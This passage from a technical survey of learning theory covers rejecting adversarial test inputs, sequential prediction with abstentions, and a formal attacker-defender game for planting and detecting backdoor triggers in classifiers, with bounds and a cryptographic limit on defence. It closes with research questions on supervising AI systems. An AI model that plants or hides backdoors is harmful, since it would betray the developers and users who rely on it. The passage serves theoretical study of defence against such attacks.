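When the algorithm stops, $h$ errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. The correct labelling belongs to $H$ and agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ made more errors than this on the accepted inputs, the correct labelling would have qualified as $c$ and the algorithm would have continued. This guarantee doesn't require identifying the correct labelling.

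The algorithm also rejects few genuine inputs. It never rejects a training example, so the region it rejects contains none of the $n$ random examples from $P$ and is probably small under $P$. The region is defined by at most $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons between hypotheses, so its probability is of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms. Setting $\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{d/n}$ balances the errors against the false rejections. With $d=10$ and a million examples of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues' explicit bound is about 2% for each.

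For example, suppose the correct labelling is positive on some interval and negative elsewhere. The positive training examples run from 3 to 7, and the nearest negative ones are at 2 and 9, so the training data don't determine where between 7 and 9 the interval ends. Some interval that fits the data disagrees with $h$ at 8, so if the adversary sends thousands of copies of that input, the algorithm rejects them all. Few genuine inputs lie between 7 and 9, since otherwise some would have appeared in training.

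How useful this protection is depends on what happens to rejected inputs. The share of inputs the learner rejects is at most the share it rejects falsely plus the share the adversary has replaced. If the adversary has replaced every input, the learner may reject them all. Rejecting everything is fine for a filter that passes suspicious images to a moderator, but not for a system that has to act at once. The protection also requires the correct labels to stay the same between training and testing.

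If labels are noisy and the best hypothesis errs on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general fall below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. Even with perfect labels, an error rate of 2% on a million inputs allows 20,000 mistakes. The rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, so a more careful algorithm wouldn't reduce that number by much.

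If inputs arrive one at a time, an adversary who chooses all of them can make even intervals on a line impossible to learn with few errors and few abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a weaker adversary, who chooses the inputs in some rounds while the rest come from a fixed distribution. An abstention counts as an error only if the input came from that distribution.

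*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) examines how wrong answers trade off against needless abstentions in this setting. One of its methods keeps a bank of clean examples from earlier rounds. If the bank's size is proportional to $N$, the probability of abstaining needlessly in a new clean round is of order $d/N$, so doubling the bank roughly halves that probability.

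### Backdoors

A developer may also face an adversary who tampers with the hypothesis. The adversary can insert a *backdoor*, a change that leaves the classifier's behaviour the same on almost all inputs but makes it misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. The change barely affects average loss on ordinary inputs. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives, and so abstain on it. They define a game with four steps.

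1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $H$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from $H$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary input from $D$, or $f^*$ and $x^*$. It must tell which.

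The defender sees a complete description of the function it is given and can draw further inputs from $D$, but it never has both the original and the tampered function to compare. The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, defence would be impossible, because the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions and the defender could not tell them apart.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension $d$ of $H$ determines the outcome. The best probability of winning is

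$$\max\Big(\frac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of $d\varepsilon$. So the defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and may do no better than guessing if it is not.

The defence uses the fact that a class of VC dimension $d$ is learnable. Given a function and an input $x$, the defender draws $m-1$ random inputs, labels them with the function, and uses them to predict the label of $x$. A prediction rule due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has average error probability at most $d/m$. If the prediction differs from the function's output on $x$, this suggests $x$ is the trigger.

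A sample can mislead the defender if it includes one of the other inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The defender therefore keeps the samples small, repeats the procedure with new ones, and takes a majority vote. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, a sample of 25,000 inputs has at most a 25% chance of containing such an input. The prediction rule has an average error of at most 0.04%, so only a few triggers in a thousand can cause errors often enough to make the majority vote wrong.

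For the opposite bound, the attacker takes $d$ inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way, makes $D$ uniform on them, and starts from a random labelling. It then flips only the trigger's label, which changes a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs. The result is still a random labelling with a random input, which is exactly what the defender would see without a backdoor.

Limits on computing time change the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but that the converse is false. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly distributed inputs, the defender needs only the time it takes to evaluate one tree. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. A neural network is a large circuit, so low VC dimension relative to $1/\varepsilon$ doesn't by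 itself give developers a usable defence. The result for circuits concerns the worst case, though, and an attacker may be unable to hide a backdoor as well in a network produced by ordinary training.

### Questions about the remaining errors

Training a system on the inputs it meets in use reduces the mismatch between training and deployment. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), such online training gives only an average-case regret bound, and single errors can still occur. AISI has the same concern about methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. For one such method, prover-estimator debate, theory may show that the system is honest in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. AISI asks how to keep the error rate at $\varepsilon$ once the system is in use, and how to restrict what the system can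 do in the remaining cases.

For high-stakes settings, it suggests applying techniques like online training to candidate actions before the system carries one out. Like the checks in the model with a risk tolerance, this has the weakness that someone has to recognise a dangerous candidate without seeing its consequences.

The institute also wants bounds on how much harm an adversary of a given power could cause, which could range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to recommending a hundredfold overdose. In the notation used here, that would be a bound on $M$. If designers could cap the loss of any action at 10, an error rate of one in 10,000 would add at most 0.001 to the expected loss per action, and no single error would be catastrophic.

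A system that declines hard questions also removes its answers to them from the training data. AISI asks for methods that let a system decline unsafe or uncertain items while the overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded. Liaw and Plaut's learner faces the same trade-off, and their impossibility result shows that abstaining isn't always compatible with low regret.

The institute also asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ even if the environment contains *traps* (states from which the learner can't recover) and doesn't match any of the learner's hypotheses. It proposes password-guessing games as a test. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, so their guarantee doesn't cover such a mismatch. They also leave open whether a learner with a mentor can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing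 more slowly than $T$ in a single long episode where its actions change later states, some of them irreversibly.
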